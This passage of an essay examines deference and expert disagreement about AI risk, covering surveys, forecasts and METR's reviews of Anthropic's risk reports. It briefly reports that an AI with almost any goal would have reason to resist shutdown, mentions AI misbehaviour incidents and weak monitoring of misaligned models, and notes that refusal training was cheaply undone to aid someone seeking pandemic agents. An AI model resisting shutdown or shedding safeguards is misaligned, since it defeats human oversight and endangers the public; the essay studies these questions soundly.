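Benson-Tilsen answered that each question was hard enough to fill at least a career, and that he certainly couldn't have mastered them when he was starting out. Dai asked whether the real cause of the deference was youth, human nature, or a salary from an institute that Yudkowsky founded. Benson-Tilsen said human nature was part of it, but being paid had made him feel more obliged not to defer. He also said it was "literally impossible to not defer", and that people can only choose which questions to stop deferring on first.

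The disagreement between Dai and Benson-Tilsen was partly a misunderstanding. Benson-Tilsen calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on AI risk, and Dai thought he was defending deference to Yudkowsky. Benson-Tilsen meant that deferring to Yudkowsky had gone badly even though Yudkowsky was the best strategic thinker.

Benson-Tilsen is surely right that nobody can avoid deferring. But if you can choose which questions to stop deferring on first, the one you are about to spend years on should be near the top of the list, which is close to what Dai was saying. Benson-Tilsen had himself told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. Dai's claim that the mistakes were obvious is harder to accept. A student in 2016 who read both men would at least have learned that there was a question to study, but she would have had to study it for a long time to know that Dai was right, if he was.

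### Acting on steps you haven't checked

People have to act long before they have finished checking the arguments. Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, thinks this is fine as long as they know which steps they haven't checked. Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, first decided that AI safety research was useful because superintelligence would be a big deal and nobody knew what goal to give it. He later noticed that he had skipped several objections. AI might gain power gradually, some other upheaval might come first, or it might be too early to do useful work. He thinks there are good answers to all of these, and he doesn't regret believing the conclusion. His mistake was not realising that he had only a sketch of an argument.

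Shlegeris compares this to working with a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician who hasn't yet proved some step can type "sorry" in its place, and Lean will check the rest as if she had proved it. Shlegeris wants people to know where the sorrys are in their own beliefs. One of them might be "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so". You can still believe the claim and act on it, but now you know what kind of news should change your mind.

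He also wants a community where people aren't embarrassed to say that an argument doesn't convince them and don't look foolish for trusting someone else. He once asked an AI safety researcher how a project would make powerful AI easier to align if the project went as well as possible, and the researcher hadn't really thought about it.

You can know where an argument's gaps are without knowing how much they matter. If an argument has five unchecked steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%. Shlegeris prefers to weigh many small arguments instead of relying on one long chain, which helps unless the small arguments all depend on the same unchecked step. Shlegeris also wrote that effective altruists generally have better opinions the longer they have been around. Ngo replied with a related worry, that on any question where the movement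 is systematically wrong, its veterans will have worse opinions, and the other members won't notice because they share them.

### How newcomers learn the arguments

Many people now enter the field through fellowships that last eight to twelve weeks. In 2026, someone who had talked one-to-one with about 75 fellows across five programmes estimated that a large fraction could neither explain from scratch even one way AI might cause a catastrophe nor predict what a leading alignment researcher would say about a new question. This person admitted to fitting the description too. The estimate is based on informal chats, mostly with fellows in AI governance, rather than on a test.

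The explanation is believable. Fellows have little time, their mentors want help with existing projects, and a finished paper will help them get a job more than a better understanding of why alignment is hard. It is also awkward to admit, on a programme about existential risk, that you don't know why AI poses one. A chemist can do good work without asking why chemistry matters, but alignment researchers don't yet agree on the basic questions, so a fellow who can't say why alignment is hard can't easily tell whether a project is worth doing.

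One suggested exercise is to write out why AI is dangerous without looking anything up. Wherever you get stuck, you have probably been deferring. Some fellows may gain the same understanding by doing research, so it would be a mistake to replace all their projects with this exercise. Benson-Tilsen found deference hard to fix when he mentored newcomers at workshops. In *Tools for deferring gracefully* he recalls them asking one established expert after another what to work on. He never found a way to show them that they were uncritically adopting a consensus.

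*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* (2026) describes how its writer had nearly given up on having a view about timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level, such as matching human abilities. The writer reasoned that well-known forecasters such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra were smarter and better informed, so competing with them was pointless. Half joking, the writer considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result.

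Anyone who defers has to decide which forecasters to include. The average on the forecasting site Metaculus, Yudkowsky's opinion and the opinion of a machine-learning professor who has thought about the matter for twenty minutes are very different things to defer to. You can't choose well between them without knowing something about AI. "There exists no neutral deferring," the writer concludes. Averaging forecasts doesn't avoid this problem, because the quality of a pooled forecast depends on the forecasters being independent of one another.

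So the writer decided to learn the subject, and guessed that it "surely doesn't take that long". That sounds optimistic compared with Benson-Tilsen's estimate that each question takes a career. But it takes much less than a career to find out which forecasters have built their own model and which are repeating someone else's number.

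## What to believe when leading AI scientists disagree

Someone who decides to defer to the most distinguished AI scientists still has to choose between them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could wipe out humanity, but LeCun thinks they are badly wrong. All three understand neural networks about as well as anyone does, so we can't dismiss either side as amateurs.

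Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares report in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* that his independent estimate of the chance of AI killing us all is above 50%. In public he has usually said 10% to 20%, to allow for the opinions of less worried people he knows. In 2025 he suggested giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. The same year, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build an AI that explains and predicts things without having goals of its own, and that could monitor AIs that do have goals.

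*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that LeCun thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero. He doesn't expect language models to reach human-level intelligence, and he left Meta to start a company that builds a different kind of AI. He also thinks engineers can make powerful AI safe by design, much as they made jet engines reliable. When Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own idea, an AI that can only pursue the goals people give it, within built-in limits. So he and Hinton agree that a powerful AI would need safety built into its design, but they disagree about how hard that is and whether anyone will manage it in time.

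### What AI experts know about the arguments

Perhaps many sceptics haven't heard the case for worrying. Severin Field tested this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Of those, 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field had reached through a fellowship in Cambridge.

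The respondents rated how well they knew four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms. They then rated how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", read a short passage, and rated the statements again.

For 63% of them, "instrumental convergence" was at most a name they had heard. It is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself, since it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. A third knew no more than the name of the alignment problem itself. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

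People can know an idea without knowing what specialists call it. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Many of them had presumably done it. Similarly, 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts. Field would have learned more by using Feynman's test, which is to ask people to explain an idea without using its name.

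Respondents who were familiar with instrumental convergence were a little less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Familiarity was almost unrelated to whether people thought AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with a correlation of 0.09. The difference was larger on whether we could always turn off a badly behaved AI. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AIs more capable than we are, 15% thought we could, compared with 41% of the rest.

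Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The correlations can't show this, because worry may lead people to read about AI safety rather than the other way round. The safety researchers could also account for most of the link, since they know the vocabulary from their jobs and are much more worried than everyone else. If they scored two points higher on the five-point familiarity scale, a rough calculation gives a correlation of nearly −0.2, even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone else.

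The low response rate makes this worse. Suppose knowledge and worry are unrelated among machine-learning researchers as a whole, but sceptics who know the arguments are tired of them and delete the survey email. The well-informed people who reply will then be mostly worried, and knowledge and worry will appear correlated.

The reading passages are a better test, because Field assigned them at random. One, by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the case for worry. Another was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the theory that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, because each passage took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people continued past it.

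A sceptic could also use the survey to argue the opposite. Respondents who knew about Markov random fields, an advanced tool in machine learning, were more likely to agree that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to worry about. That correlation was 0.28, slightly stronger than the one between knowing about instrumental convergence and being concerned. I don't think this shows that learning more machine learning makes people worry less, but the inference is no worse than Field's.

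### Larger surveys and forecasting records

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of AI researchers. Field reports that roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate for human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, so Hinton is more worried than most of his colleagues and LeCun is less worried.

We shouldn't take these numbers as careful forecasts. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to do every *job*, the answer was 2116. Few people who had thought hard about the subject would give answers 69 years apart to such similar questions.

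Opinion has probably shifted again since then. In September 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a number of researchers and industry leaders now thought the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to slow its development soon. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, attributed this to a series of incidents in which AIs misbehaved and an apparent acceleration in progress.

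We could ask who has predicted well instead of counting opinions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought AI experts together with "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

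The institute later checked the forecasts on short-term questions whose answers were known by 2025. Neither group was clearly more accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. People who did better on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction. We therefore can't use track records to decide which group to believe about the long run, though they are a reason to distrust any reassurance that depends on AI improving slowly.

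### Why well-informed people disagree

Yudkowsky and Soares blame the disagreement on the field's immaturity. By contrast, they say, practically everyone on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that thermonuclear war could be a global catastrophe. Immaturity normally keeps us safe, because physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter couldn't have built a bomb. But AI companies train their systems without understanding how they work inside. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists growing ever larger bombs that they don't understand, while two-thirds of the most decorated physicists warn of deadly radiation and the rest scoff.

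Yudkowsky and Soares are right that this kind of disagreement shouldn't reassure anybody, and they admit that it doesn't establish their thesis. Experts in an immature field will disagree whether or not the danger is real, so the disagreement is hardly evidence of danger. It also counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's own confidence. If nobody understands these systems well enough to say they are safe, how can Yudkowsky be nearly certain they will kill us? His usual answer is that some outcomes are easy to predict without the details. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without foreseeing a single move. That seems right about chess, but the analogy applies only if the AI will be working against us, which is a large part of what LeCun denies.

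Nielsen thinks the two sides start from different assumptions, and he identifies these by answering a sceptic's objections one at a time. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent AI to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. The sceptic says that developers will train the AI to refuse. Nielsen replies that other people can undo the training, and cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars he could make an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. The sceptic doubts that anyone wants the end of the world. Nielsen points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse and made sarin, a nerve gas.

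Nielsen thinks the sceptic's best reply is that society will see smaller problems first and adapt, as it did when countries agreed to protect the ozone layer. He expects this to work for a while. But adapting depends on AI improving slowly enough for governments and other institutions to keep up, and he doubts that AI will improve that slowly.

This is more useful than knowing that the field is immature, because it shows which claims to examine. Someone who doubts only that AIs will turn on their makers still has reason to fear the cultist, unlike someone who thinks AI will never become that capable. LeCun's built-in limits, for instance, might keep an AI from pursuing goals of its own, but they would also have to withstand attempts by people to remove them.

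Knowing the assumptions also helps with the problem Benson-Tilsen described, that a borrowed belief is hard to revise. Say two experts agree that superintelligent AI, if anyone builds it this century, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. One thinks it is 90% likely to be built and the other only 5%, so they put the risk at 18% and 1%. Then a company builds it. Both experts should now say 20%, but someone who had only averaged their estimates, and believed 9.5%, would not know how to revise that figure.

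### Averaging the experts

Epistemic modesty is the position that you should give your own judgement no more weight than that of equally well-placed people. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who later worked on preventing pandemics, defended a strong version in his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He argues that if you and someone else have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it, your opinion is no more likely to be right because it's yours. He concludes that you should believe roughly what well-placed people believe on average, counting yourself as at most one of them. Lewis still wants people to think for themselves, and he recommends keeping track of both your independent view and the one you hold after considering everybody else's. Hinton does this when he puts his independent estimate at 50% but gives 10% to 20% after considering other people's views.

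I find the argument hard to fault when the people involved are equally well placed, but it is much harder to apply to AI risk. You have to decide whether the relevant experts are machine-learning researchers, safety researchers or superforecasters, and we have seen that these groups give very different answers. You also have to find out how many of them reached their views independently, to allow for information cascades.

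The method of averaging matters a lot. If one expert puts the risk at 50% and another at 0.01%, the ordinary average is about 25%. But many statisticians prefer to multiply the experts' odds and take the square root. The odds here are 1 to 1 and about 1 to 10,000, which gives about 1 to 100, or a risk of about 1%. Someone who defers to experts could defend either figure.

### When an argument can replace an expert

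Yudkowsky gives a reason to prefer arguments to averages in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a pavement that usually becomes slippery when a sprinkler runs. The sprinkler is on for a tenth of the night, so if you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%. Learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

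Yudkowsky thinks that true claims tend to have good arguments for them and that good arguments convince experts, so an expert's belief is a sign that a good argument exists. Once you know the argument fully and can judge it, he writes, you have "very little left to learn from authority".

How much an expert's endorsement should still move you after you have read the argument depends on how well you can judge the argument. For example, you might think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a strong argument for it would turn up 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The expert can always tell whether an argument is strong. If you can too, and you find this one strong, your odds triple and your probability rises to 75%. The expert's endorsement should not raise it further, because you already know the argument is strong.

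Now suppose you misjudge an argument's strength 30% of the time. You will find the argument strong 54% of the time if the claim is true (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) and 38% of the time if it is false (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3). Finding it strong should therefore raise your confidence in the claim to only 59% (54/92). If the expert then tells you that the argument really is strong, your confidence should rise to 75%, but it should fall to 33% if she tells you the argument is weak, however good it looked to you.

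A poor reader has good reason to defer to a reliable expert, but experts can disagree. Suppose each expert misjudges a fifth of arguments. If one finds the argument strong and another finds it weak, their verdicts cancel out and you are back at the 59% you reached from your own reading. If two find it strong and one finds it weak, as with Hinton and Bengio against LeCun, your confidence should rise to about 69%, provided all three judged independently. Cutting your own error rate from 30% to 10% would raise it as much without asking any of them.

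Nobody knows their own error rate. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that popular cranks succeed because audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical arguments. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that people who try to check the evidence on global warming for themselves will do even worse than people who try to choose an authority, because there is so much evidence to check. The central arguments about AI risk are much shorter, and a patient layperson can follow most of them. But they are made in words rather than algebra, so they are easy to misjudge.

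The essay also assumes that you have the whole argument. Yudkowsky accepts that a good authority is more likely to know of any opposing evidence, and that you can't make up for this by listening to the evidence she gives you. Robin Hanson objected in the comments that people rarely present a full case, and that the arguments they give are often only a small part of what convinced them.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

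Some of the evidence about AI risk is inside the companies, where even the most careful outside reader can't see it. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. Anthropic had used a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was reassured mainly by its own tests and by the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

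In another risk report, published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). METR's reviewers read the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. The withheld examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who judged all the published evidence correctly could therefore still have overestimated the monitoring.

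The reviewers worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's word. Even for those who saw it, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to put it together. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic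 risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders could then form their own views on the difficult scientific questions, though they would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying. They could also see which evaluators do good work, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones. More people could then follow Feynman's advice to ask how anyone found something out.

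Some critics don't think METR is the right organisation to review Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no powers that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It has still published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, which is some evidence of independence, but outsiders can't tell what a less friendly reviewer would have found. An inspector with a legal right of access wouldn't need Anthropic's permission, but the rest of us would still have to take the inspector's word for whatever stayed secret.
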